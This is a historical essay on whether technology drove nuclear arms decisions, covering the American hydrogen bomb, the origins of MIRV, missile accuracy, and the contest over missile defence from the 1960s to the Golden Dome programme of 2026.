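Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still found it "impossible to say whether or not any thermonuclear weapon is feasible". Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use a small fission explosion to compress and ignite a separate mass of fusion fuel of any size. A test of the design on 1 November 1952 released 10 megatons.

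Oppenheimer's phrase comes from the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. He testified that the 1949 programme had made so little technical sense that you could reasonably argue against wanting the bomb even if it were available, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that a lawyer also asked him whether the advisers had opposed only a crash programme in 1949, and he answered that they had opposed the programme itself.

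Oppenheimer's remark helps explain why scientific opposition collapsed in 1951, but it can't explain Truman's decision, which came a year before the design he called "sweet" existed. Even Oppenheimer's own change of mind may have had another cause. A commentary in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes it largely to his belief that the Soviet Union would inevitably build the bomb once someone had shown it could work.

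### What waiting would have cost

York tried to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice, first in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and then at greater length in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He compared the real course of events with two imagined ones. In both, the United States improves its fission bombs but forgoes the Super, and the Soviet Union ignores the American example. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tests a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that draws part of its energy from fusion, as it really did. York thought this would have given the Soviet Union no advantage, because the United States would already have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb it tested in November 1952. He thought the Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme, with much better computers and more experimental data than in 1950, and he expected that programme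 to produce a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

York's two imagined histories differ in the date of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the worst plausible case, it comes in 1955, as in reality, and the two countries get the bomb within months of each other. In the case York thought most probable, it comes in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists lack the stimulus of the 1952 American test and whatever they might have learned from its fallout. Turning a prototype into a stockpile takes years, and the United States had the larger production capacity, so he concluded that even the worst case would not have upset the nuclear balance. He also thought there was some chance, though much less than even, that a delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could negotiate a limit.

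His estimate of the Soviet delay is the weaker part of his argument. Yuli Khariton, who directed the main Soviet weapons laboratory, said after the Cold War that his side had learned nothing useful from the American fallout. The worst case does not depend on whether the Soviets learned from it, but it assumes that Americans starting in 1953 would have found Teller and Ulam's idea about as quickly as they did in 1950 and 1951.

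In each of York's alternative scenarios, both countries have the hydrogen bomb by 1958. He and Teller therefore agreed that a refusal would probably delay the weapon without preventing it, but they disagreed about how dangerous the delay would be. In York's account, however, the United States returns to the hydrogen bomb because of a Soviet test. Without a rival, his argument gives no reason to expect the weapon by any particular date.

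### How one missile delivers several warheads

A MIRVed missile flies like an ordinary one until its main engines burn out. Its payload then separates on a small powered stage called the bus. The bus moves onto a ballistic path to the first target and releases a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects the warhead from the heat of falling through the atmosphere. The bus then shifts to a new path, releases the next vehicle, and continues until it is empty (Kaur, 2022). All the targets must lie within an area called the footprint, whose size depends on how far the bus can change course.

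The American navy chose an earlier, cruder system for its Polaris A-3 missile, which scattered several warheads in a fixed pattern around a single target. This system made defense harder, but it could not attack separate targets. Steering each warhead to its own target required rocket engines that could restart in space, better gyroscopes, computers small enough to fit on a missile, and light thermonuclear warheads. All of these became available in the early 1960s, several of them through work done for other purposes.

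### York's case that MIRV was unstoppable

York traced these separate lines of work in *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Transtage, the upper stage of the Titan III space rocket, could place several satellites in different orbits one after another, which is nearly the same task as dropping warheads on different cities, though its designers had no weapon in mind. Meanwhile the Air Force and the Navy had several military requirements of their own, and ideas and engineers moved among the programmes. York concluded that an administrator who blocked one path would have failed, because the work would have continued along others. He also thought that several of the many arguments for deployment were sufficient by themselves. He wrote that MIRVs would still have appeared on ICBMs at about the same time if the network had been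 cut at any point.

The best evidence that MIRV did not depend on one inventor comes from a classified Livermore history that the government later released in part. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976) credits several independent inventors with important contributions to the idea in late 1962 and early 1963. Engineers at the aircraft company Convair had considered putting several warheads on the Atlas missile as early as 1957, and in April 1960 the Able-Star space vehicle released more than one satellite from a single platform. If no single inventor was essential, stopping one would have changed little.

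York's publisher, SIPRI, treated MIRV as an exception. Its summary of his study says that sufficiently strong and willing political leaders could generally prevent a major weapon at any stage, but calls MIRV a special situation because it was so closely tied to the arms race as a whole. The summary therefore does not support a law about all weapons.

### Targets, missile defence and a ceiling on missiles

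In *The Origin of MIRV*, Leitenberg replied that York had treated development and deployment as a single decision. He accepted that Transtage may have helped advocates show that MIRV was feasible, but denied that it was the cause of MIRV, because officials were already looking for a way to deliver several warheads. "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons", he wrote. He pointed to the Soviet Union, whose early Venus probes had shown that it could eject a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite, yet no Soviet MIRV followed for more than a decade.

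His account of the reasons draws on Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV*, Ronald Tammen's *MIRV and the Arms Race* and Harvey Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development*, all from the 1970s. Leitenberg thought the real aim of MIRV was to cover more targets, though officials usually told the public that the United States needed it to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Foster told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more aim points than they had Minuteman missiles, and that MIRV was "originally born" to split up the payload. Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, testified in March 1969 that Congress had funded MIRV before anyone knew of the defence system around Moscow. The main approvals came in the budget review of autumn 1964. That November the Navy was ordered to put MIRVs and better guidance on its new submarine missile, Poseidon.

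This testimony is weaker evidence than Leitenberg supposed. Laird ruled out the Moscow system as the cause, but a government can also react to a defence it only expects. In early 1958 a Pentagon committee had already recommended multiple warheads against a possible Soviet ABM system. Ruchonnet treats fear of such a system and the growing target list as independent reasons for multiple warheads, either of which would probably have been enough. In 1961 the president's science advisers noted that, for want of firm intelligence, analysts were modelling the Soviet threat on the American Nike-Zeus system, which means that the first defence multiple warheads had to defeat was largely an American design.

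The reasons officials gave for MIRVs also changed over time. Five years after Laird's testimony, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told senators, referring to MIRV, that the United States "would not deploy it in the absence of ABM". Krepon collected these statements in *Why MIRV?* and concluded that advocates offered many reasons to see which would have the most effect. In a 1967 interview with *Life* magazine, McNamara said that MIRVs would exhaust Soviet defences and match the size of weapons better to their targets, but called it "more important" that the country was "capitalizing on a major new technological advance". This does not quite fit Leitenberg's distinction between means and reasons, because McNamara gave the availability of the means as a reason.

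The number of targets also depended partly on technology. Planners were short of warheads because they wanted to attack military sites as well as cities, and because new methods of gathering intelligence kept adding sites to the list. A Soviet lead did not cause the shortage, since Leitenberg himself says that American missiles and bombers outnumbered Soviet ones by about ten to one in the early 1960s.

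McNamara also favored MIRV because it helped him deal with his own armed services. He had fixed the number of American missiles, and when the Air Force wanted more, he could refuse because each missile could now cover several targets. He also doubted that ABM systems would work, and with MIRV he could argue against building one because cheap additional warheads could overwhelm it.

Parts of the Air Force saw this and resisted. Its leaders, including General Curtis LeMay, preferred large warheads to small ones, and the air staff feared that accepting MIRV would weaken the case for a bigger missile force. They were also reluctant to trust a complex and unproven mechanism, though Ruchonnet found no record of a technical argument that MIRV could not work. The Air Force, which was to operate the land-based MIRV, was therefore divided about it until the mid-1960s, while a civilian secretary favoured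 it as a way to save money. This was not simply a case of soldiers and contractors pushing a new device on reluctant politicians.

Contractors did push for new missile technology, however. In the summer of 1964, an Air Force contractor proposed independently targeted warheads (MIRV) for submarine missiles, while the Navy was planning a simpler weapon. An engine company had spent years trying to sell the Air Force a wider third stage for Minuteman. In Greenwood's account, technical opportunity, rivalry between organisations, the preferences of senior officials, and uncertainty about Soviet plans worked together. People who disagreed about nuclear strategy could support MIRV for different reasons.

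Multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) met almost no opposition when it might have mattered. In 1962, scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses had already foreseen the main objection, that MIRVs give an advantage to whichever side fires first. But Potter (1977) dates significant opposition only from 1965, when the government had already approved the programme. Nobody seriously tried to stop MIRVs in the years when the decision lay with a few officials, though York may be right that an attempt would have failed.

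### What the extra warheads could destroy

The choice of warheads shows which targets MIRV suited. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared a single 10-megaton warhead with ten warheads of 50 kilotons each. Leitenberg identified the second package as the one planned for Poseidon. The ten small warheads have one-twentieth of the large one's total explosive power. The area that a bomb devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so together they would devastate only about 29 per cent of the area that the large one could, which makes them a worse choice for levelling one very large city.

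The comparison changes when the targets are scattered. Airfields, radar stations and unprotected missile sites are "soft", so a small warhead landing nearby is enough to destroy one. Ten small warheads can therefore destroy ten such targets, nine more than a single warhead of any size. Against hardened silos, Nitze's figure was that the ten would destroy only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many as the single large warhead, which makes each small warhead 12 to 17 per cent as effective as the large one. A 50-kiloton warhead has to land nearly six times closer than the large one to crush a silo, according to the cube-root rule for blast.

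Guidance could make up much of the difference. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads fall. If C is that radius and R is the distance at which the warhead can destroy the silo, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²)

Leitenberg cited calculations by the strategic analyst Desmond Ball that a 50-kiloton warhead with a circular error of an eighth of a mile has about a 62 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. A silo attacked by three such warheads survives only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 5.5 per cent, so the attack succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the failures are independent, although one explosion can destroy or deflect the warheads arriving behind it.

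A 62 per cent chance corresponds to an R about 1.2 times C. Halving the error doubles that ratio to about 2.4 and raises the chance for a single warhead to about 98 per cent. This is a larger gain than two additional warheads would provide, and it frees those warheads to attack other silos. But according to figures that Leitenberg took from Tsipis, the Soviet Union built silos to withstand 100 pounds per square inch before about 1970, 300 in the early 1970s, and later perhaps 2,500, so an American missile could gain the ability to destroy silos and then lose it.

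### Why MIRV outlived its public justification

The 1972 treaty that strictly limited ABM systems came close to a natural experiment. If the United States had built MIRVs to penetrate Soviet defences, the treaty left it with much less reason to deploy them. It had put the first MIRVed Minuteman III into service in June 1970 and the first Poseidon in 1971, and it kept deploying them after the treaty. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, said later that "we did not really consider giving them up".

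The negotiations made it harder to give up MIRVs. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled that each side proposed a ban designed to suit itself. The American version would have stopped deployment but let the United States, which had finished its tests, keep producing and storing MIRVs. The Soviet version would have stopped production and deployment, a ban the Americans could not verify, but allowed the testing that the Soviet Union still needed. Krepon adds that Nixon and Kissinger feared an outcry from the Pentagon and Congress if they gave MIRVs up. In public, officials argued that inspectors could not be sure whether a large Soviet missile already tested with three unguided warheads had a MIRV version. Senator Henry Jackson warned that the Soviet Union, with its larger missiles, could gain a lead that the United States would never close.

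Jackson's forecast supported restricting MIRVs as much as keeping them, because bigger missiles can carry more warheads. The Soviet Union put its first MIRVs on ICBMs in 1974 or 1975 and on submarines in 1978. American intelligence had expected the land-based ones in 1971. The heaviest of the Soviet missiles, the SS-18, carried eight to ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III.

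The events after 1972 show that missile defence alone cannot explain MIRV. They are consistent with Leitenberg's account, since the list of targets had not shrunk, and with the domestic-structure explanation, since the programme by then had factories, budgets and defenders in Congress. Action-reaction is the simplest explanation for the Soviet deployment. Ruchonnet opened his history by asking why Moscow was paying for MIRVs when it faced no extensive American or Chinese missile defence. One answer is that it was matching the United States, which already had them.

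### Accuracy and the direction of progress

The gains in missile accuracy that York described to the Senate continued because laboratories, contractors and officers who wanted to hit silos kept working for them. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance based largely on interviews with the people who designed it, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie disputed the impression that nobody could have stopped this trend. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had to persuade sceptical physicists that inertial guidance could work, and then find military sponsors who would pay for ever greater precision.

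MacKenzie's most useful comparison is with civil aviation. Airlines also bought inertial navigation, which rests on the same physics. Once the error in an aircraft's calculated position grew by no more than about a nautical mile an hour, airlines asked manufacturers for reliability and lower cost rather than more accuracy. If the technology followed a path of its own, accuracy should have kept improving for airlines as it did for the military. MacKenzie argued that a technical trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers who expect accuracy to improve, and expect their rivals to improve it too, invest in improving it.

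Poseidon gives some support to both MacKenzie and York. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make the missile significantly more accurate, then withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. He tried again the next year and Congress removed the funds. In 1968 the Pentagon had begun advanced development of a guidance system that corrects a missile's course by sighting a star, but it dropped the work in 1970. Legislators had stopped an improvement that engineers were ready to pursue. The Senate's success lasted about four years. The Trident missile, whose advanced development began in December 1971, included a new version of star-sighting guidance, and by mid-1973 Schlesinger had started further programmes to improve accuracy.

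### American and Soviet innovation

Almost all of this evidence is American. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared the two superpowers in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), using short-range nuclear weapons as his main case. He found that American innovations usually began at the bottom, with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility, built support among colleagues, and promoted it to Congress and the services. They often cited a foreign threat at that stage, before senior officials gave their approval. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged such initiatives. Designers might explore an idea at a low level, but a major programme generally began after the leadership noticed a foreign development and ordered a response. Once the leadership had decided, it could concentrate resources on a scale that American advocates rarely could.

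Evangelista's pattern fits MIRV fairly well. In the United States, several inventors and contractors promoted versions of the idea before McNamara took it up. The Soviet Union had part of the technology early but deployed MIRVs years after the United States, then improved them quickly. The pattern also fits the Soviet atomic bomb, which the leadership made a priority after Hiroshima. The American hydrogen bomb is a mixed case, because Teller had promoted it from below for years but it became a priority only after a Soviet test.

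If Evangelista is right, pressure from below arises only in certain institutions, so the same technical possibility can lead to a weapon programme in one country but not another. However, he had limited access to Soviet archives, and a country that usually develops weapons second will look reactive whatever its designers wanted.

### Which version of the claim fits

The dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a finished invention forced the government's hand.

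| Step | American hydrogen bomb | American MIRV |
|---|---|---|
| Early idea | 1942 | 1957 for several warheads on one missile; 1962–63 for separate targets |
| Main strategic reason | Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Possible Soviet missile defence, from 1958; more targets than missiles, 1961–62 |
| Government commitment | January 1950 | Autumn 1964 to spring 1965 |
| Workable design | Early 1951 | From 1966 |
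| First full test | November 1952 | August 1968 |

The MIRV row for design needs explaining because the government committed itself to the programme before changing the missile to suit the payload. When McNamara approved the programme, the existing Minuteman II was too weak to carry a useful load of warheads over the full range. Ruchonnet dates the real start of the design to 1966, when the Pentagon agreed to enlarge the missile's third stage.

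The strong version does not explain the 1950 decision on the Super, even if it requires only that officials expected the bomb to work. Oppenheimer's committee gave it a better than even chance and still advised against it, while Teller, who largely agreed about the odds, wanted it built. Truman made his decision mainly because of the prospect of a Soviet bomb.

The moderate version fits the record better, especially for MIRV, which made it cheaper to add warheads and so easier to avoid deciding how many were necessary. The ceiling on land-based missiles stayed at 1,000, but converting 550 of them to carry three warheads each raised the number of warheads to 2,100. Submarines carried more than 5,000 more. Five thousand warheads of 50 kilotons can destroy about as much area as 680 of one megaton, well above the 400 delivered weapons that McNamara had said would do enough damage to deter the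 Soviet Union. Planners who wanted to attack military sites could justify the larger number, but their target list had grown along with the means of finding and hitting targets.

Officials still refused some of what engineers offered them. The Air Force cancelled a heavier warhead, the Mark 17, in 1968 because its extra yield did not justify deploying it. It studied a package of seven very small warheads, the Mark 18, but never authorised full development. Of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 450 kept a single warhead.

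## Missile defence and the missiles built to defeat it, from the 1960s to 2026

The contest over missile defence began in the early 1960s and had not ended by November 2026. The 1972 treaty that undercut the public case for MIRVs was part of it. Engineers began work on some missiles before the defence they were meant to beat existed, and governments kept paying for others after the defence had stopped growing. This history only partly fits the usual account, in which one side builds a defence and the other then builds missiles to beat it.

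### Moscow's interceptors and the American answer

The Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow in the early 1960s, while the American missile force was growing fast. The system's interceptors carried nuclear warheads that would explode near incoming ones. Time's *The ABM* noted that Moscow made no secret of the work, but according to Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's former deputy, the American government did not acknowledge it until late 1966.

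American engineers began looking for ways to get past missile defences in the late 1950s, when there was no Soviet system to study. Their devices, known as penetration aids, work because a light balloon follows the same path in space as a heavy warhead. A missile can release balloons as decoys, or clouds of metal strips that reflect radar. An attacker can also explode a warhead at high altitude to blind the radar temporarily. Air resistance slows the light decoys during re-entry, so a defender who waits can pick out the real warheads, but then has less than a minute to hit them. The most reliable way to get past a defence is to send more warheads than the defender has interceptors.

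George Rathjens, a chemist who had worked in Pentagon weapons research and at the government's arms control agency, described the result in a talk to physicists, printed in IEEE Spectrum (1969). Moscow had 67 interceptors. One Poseidon submarine would carry about 160 warheads, so less than half its load could exhaust the defence. He estimated that this response would cost about $100 million, against perhaps $500 million to $1 billion for the Moscow system. The United States was instead converting 31 of its 41 missile submarines and much of its Minuteman force, which he called an overreaction by a factor of about a hundred. He expected Moscow to suffer more damage in a war than it would have with no defence.

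A top-secret American memorandum supports Rathjens on the quantities. It summarises a paper by a Colonel Wood, who saw little need for more intelligence on the Soviet ABM system. According to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger defence than its intelligence agencies expected. But planners also wanted the extra warheads to cover more targets, so Rathjens was wrong to treat the whole programme as a reaction to the Soviet Union.

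Wood made an exception for the Tallinn system, a larger Soviet network built to defend against aircraft. Some analysts had taken it for a second missile defence, and it might have acquired that ability later. The United States prepared to counter it as a missile defence. Rathjens reported a common belief that the Soviet Union had built it to stop the B-70, a bomber that the United States never put into service.

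Britain had only four missile submarines and could not rely on having enough warheads to overwhelm Moscow's interceptors. It spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a package of decoys and toughened warheads designed to get past them. Chevaline entered service in 1982, ten years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the number of interceptors.

### Sentinel becomes Safeguard

China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 but had no missile that could reach the United States when McNamara announced Sentinel in September 1967. Planners expected the first Chinese ICBMs around 1975. Rathjens said that by August 1968 revised intelligence showed the Chinese threat was not developing as forecast, but the government went ahead with Sentinel anyway.

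On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would first protect Minuteman silos. His administration feared that the Soviet Union would enlarge its force of SS-9s, heavy missiles that could attack the silos. Safeguard used nearly the same radars and interceptors as Sentinel. The equipment had outlasted its original justification, as the moderate version of the technological imperative predicts. Donald Brennan, a Hudson Institute strategist who spoke for the ABM at the same meeting as Rathjens, countered that engineers had long developed the components for both purposes and that McNamara had mentioned protecting Minuteman in his 1967 speech.

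Protecting silos is easier than protecting cities. A silo can survive an explosion a mile away that would flatten a city, and a defence that saves only some of the missiles still preserves the ability to retaliate. Rathjens accepted this but thought Safeguard was badly designed for it. Each site depended on a single radar that cost $150 million and was much easier to destroy than a silo, with only a few dozen interceptors to protect it. He calculated that the system would cost at least $25 million to $100 million for each ICBM it saved, when a new ICBM cost about $4 million.

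The Federation of American Scientists' *New FAS Statement Opposing ABM* (1969) opposed the revised plan, Safeguard, but conceded that it was perhaps less provocative than a defence of cities. A writer in The Spectator (1969) judged it a much less dangerous way to protect the Minuteman missiles than firing them on warning of an attack or building more of them. The Senate approved Safeguard in August 1969 by a single vote.

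### Why the two sides fall out of step

Rathjens blamed long lead times and cautious planning. He said governments react "not to what the other fellow is doing but to our worst fears". During the supposed missile gap around 1960, fear of a large Soviet force led the United States to produce one Minuteman missile a day, although the Soviet force turned out to be small. Stopping is also difficult, as when work on MIRVs continued at full speed after the Soviet Union had halted its ABM deployment.

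He thought missile defence made this worse than any other weapon because nobody could tell how well it would work. Many people told him that a country able to send astronauts to the Moon could surely build an ABM system. He replied that Apollo's managers chose the launch date and could stop the countdown, while an ABM system must work at the moment an enemy chooses, among nuclear explosions that no test can reproduce. The attacker therefore assumes that the defence works well and builds extra warheads, while the defender assumes the opposite and builds extra interceptors.

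American forecasts of Soviet offensive forces were often too low. In 49 of the 51 that Wohlstetter checked, the Soviet Union eventually deployed more missiles or bombers than the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 it exceeded the top. American officials mostly overestimated Soviet missile defences, however. Even when a forecast is low, planners can still buy weapons for a much worse case.

A third difficulty is that a defence meant for protection can look the same as one meant to support a first strike. Suppose a state has 200 interceptors and needs two to stop each warhead. If a rival attacks with 1,000 warheads, the state can stop 100 and 900 get through. But if the state strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. The interceptors are the same in both cases, so the rival has to judge them by the second case. This is why the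 Soviet Union could fear a defence that was obviously too small to stop a full attack.

Safeguard added to the problem because its parts could also defend cities. Building them early would shorten the time the United States needed to deploy a national defence, and Rathjens did not see how Soviet planners could ignore this. In *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (Scientific American, April 1969), he warned that recent decisions on both sides might only make both less secure. Arms Control Wonk quotes him as saying that governments could not curb the arms race without reducing uncertainty about each other's intentions and capabilities. He wanted the United States to freeze its forces and negotiate at once.

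### What it costs to stop a warhead

How far a defence provokes more missiles depends partly on price. The numbers here are illustrative. If an added warhead costs $5 million and the defender needs two $10 million interceptors to stop it, the defender pays four times as much as the attacker. In general,

cost ratio = (interceptors per warhead × price of an interceptor) ÷ price of a warhead

When the ratio is above 1, the attacker can overwhelm the defence for less than the defender spends on it. In 1969 the physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the Soviet Union could offset an American ABM system for about a quarter of its cost by exhausting the interceptors, which happens to match the example. Rathjens added that cheaper methods might work for a fortieth of the cost, although the attacker could not be sure of them. Decoys, for example, cost far less than the interceptors needed to stop them.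 If a warhead travels with nine decoys that cost $100,000 each, and the radar cannot tell them apart, the defender needs 20 interceptors and spends $200 million against the attacker's $5.9 million, about 34 times as much.

Cheaper or better interceptors would reverse the cost ratio. If each interceptor cost $2.5 million and the defender used two per warhead, both sides would pay the same. At $1 million each, the defender would pay 40 per cent of what the attacker does. A radar that could distinguish decoys from warheads would remove most of the decoys' effect.

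The defender can also gain by protecting fewer targets. Suppose 100 silos each face one warhead that will certainly destroy them unless intercepted. The defender buys 20 interceptors for $200 million and secretly assigns them to ten silos, which survive. To destroy those ten as well, the attacker must add a second warhead for each of the 100 silos, because it does not know which are defended. The extra warheads cost $500 million, two and a half times what the defender spent. This works only if the radar survives, and Rathjens's main technical doubt about Safeguard was whether it would.

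An unfavourable ratio also matters less to a rich country facing a poor one. Against 20 warheads, the defender in the first example needs 40 interceptors, costing $400 million in total. Against 1,550 warheads, it would need to spend $31 billion, and more if its rival built more warheads.

### The case for defence and the treaty of 1972

Brennan started from the possibility that deterrence would fail. A nuclear war with the forces of 1969 could kill 100 to 120 million Americans, about half the country. He thought that if the Soviet Union did not greatly enlarge its forces, a defence costing $15 billion to $25 billion could reduce the losses to between 10 and 20 per cent of the population, a disaster the country might survive.

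Brennan and Bethe used similar cost estimates but measured success differently. Bethe's figure of a quarter was the cost of killing about 20 per cent of the population despite the defence. Brennan pointed out that restoring the original 100 million or more deaths would cost the Soviet Union far more, and he doubted that it would choose to pay. The defence was therefore cheap to defeat only if the attacker accepted less damage than it could inflict before. Brennan preferred both countries to spend on defences instead of missiles, and thought defences might make people feel safe enough to accept cuts in offensive weapons.

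A separate argument for a thin defence is that it might stop a small attack by a country with few missiles, or a missile launched by accident. The cost ratio hardly matters for an accidental launch because nobody is adding warheads to defeat the defence, although the missile would carry the same decoys as any other.

Supporters also argued that an American system gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. Moscow had resisted President Johnson's first attempts to discuss limits, but agreed to talks in mid-1968, after Sentinel but before Safeguard. This fits both the supporters' argument and Rathjens's explanation that the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and had come to doubt its own ABM system.

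Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It banned national missile defences but allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a single Safeguard site in North Dakota, but the House of Representatives voted to close it in October 1975, one day after it became fully operational.

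Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that the treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. But the Soviet strategic arsenal grew several-fold over the next fifteen years and the American one also expanded, which suggests that missile defence was not the main reason for building more missiles. William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, thought the treaty had apparently allowed the Soviet Union considerably more offensive nuclear weapons than it would have had otherwise. The scholar David Yost suggested that Moscow could invest more in ICBMs because it no longer had to choose between defence and other forces. The treaty's supporters can answer that an unlimited contest in defence would have produced even more warheads.

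### From Star Wars to the Russian weapons of 2018

By 1983 the Soviet Union had enough accurate MIRVs to threaten American silos. On 23 March President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began research on lasers and interceptors in space. Critics writing in Scientific American in 1984 asked whether any system could remove the nuclear threat, and whether the attempt would end the arms race as Reagan's supporters hoped. Bethe and others argued that the Soviet Union could add decoys, attack the system's satellites, or build missiles whose engines burned out before a weapon in space could reach them.

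In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then one of Reagan's advisers, made the cost ratio part of an official test, which required that a defence survive attack and that adding to it be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome it. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) never met that test. President George H. W. Bush narrowed its aim to small or accidental attacks in 1991, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, after it had cost about $30 billion. Soviet designers had meanwhile started work on a manoeuvring, gliding warhead to evade the defence, which the United States researched but never deployed.

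The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, mainly because of threats from countries other than Russia. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented a defence against such states. From 2004 the United States placed interceptors in Alaska and California, and it had 44 there by 2017.

Russia's clearest response came the next day, when it withdrew from START II. That 1993 agreement would have eliminated all ICBMs with multiple warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), but the two countries never put it into effect. The Russian parliament had made its approval depend on the survival of the ABM Treaty, so the link between missile defence and Russia's missiles was on record beforehand. Russia also had a financial motive,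 because keeping its old multiple-warhead missiles was cheaper than replacing them with a larger number of single-warhead ones.

On 1 March 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons, two of them nuclear-powered, and blamed them on the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Another, Avangard, glides through the upper atmosphere and changes course, so an interceptor designed to hit a warhead on a predictable path in space has little chance of stopping it. Avangard descended from the gliding warhead of the 1980s, so the withdrawal may have revived or speeded up the project but did not start it. Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, was to replace the ageing SS-18 and would probably have been needed anyway. The 44 American interceptors could have stopped at most a small part of a full Russian attack. The new weapons make more sense as insurance against a much larger American defence that Russia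 feared might come later.

### Golden Dome after New START

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. The first phase of the resulting programme, Golden Dome, is much more limited. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that this phase would mostly use equipment the Pentagon already owned, to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike meant to kill US leaders. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first phase is due by 2028, and a second, due in 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not yet ready.

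Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets Trump's order. Much of the difference comes from interceptors in orbit. They keep moving, so at any moment most of them are far from a missile's launch site. If one in 50 is within range, the defender must keep 50 in orbit to have one available. Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work in the long term.

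No country has yet deployed interceptors in space. The United States gave 12 companies prototype contracts in April 2026 and set aside $3.2 billion for the work. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon later dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the competition for control software after weak first-stage results. The budget office thinks the orbiting network alone could cost more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he would abandon it if it proved too expensive.

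Congress had not settled the funding either. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion through a separate party-line budget bill and only about $400 million in its regular budget (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). In November a Republican-led Senate committee cut the request sharply in a draft bill and warned that relying on the separate bill "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with the previous year's money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

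The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, had expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia offered to keep the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same, and said it had received no reply (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*). When Putin first made the offer in September 2025, he warned that American interceptors in space could undo it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking.

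Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*).

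It is too early to say what Golden Dome has caused. Russia announced Avangard seven years before Trump's order, and analysts found China's new missile silos in satellite pictures in 2021. Golden Dome could still affect how many missiles the two countries build.

### What a single sequence can prove

| Step | What its builders knew or feared | Relation to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| American penetration aids, late 1950s | A possible Soviet defence | Anticipation |
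| Moscow system, early 1960s | Growing American missile forces | Response |
| Sentinel, 1967 | A Chinese bomb, but no ICBM yet | Anticipation |
| Safeguard, 1969 | A growing SS-9 force | Existing programme with a new purpose |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Doubts about defence on both sides | Joint limit on defence; missile programmes continued |
| SDI, 1983 | Accurate Soviet MIRVs | Partly a response |
| American withdrawal, 2002 | North Korean rocket tests | Anticipation, aimed mainly at third countries |
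| Russian weapons, announced 2018 | 44 interceptors and no treaty limit | Part response, part existing programmes |
| Golden Dome, 2025 | Missiles in Russia, China and North Korea | Response, relying at first on existing equipment |

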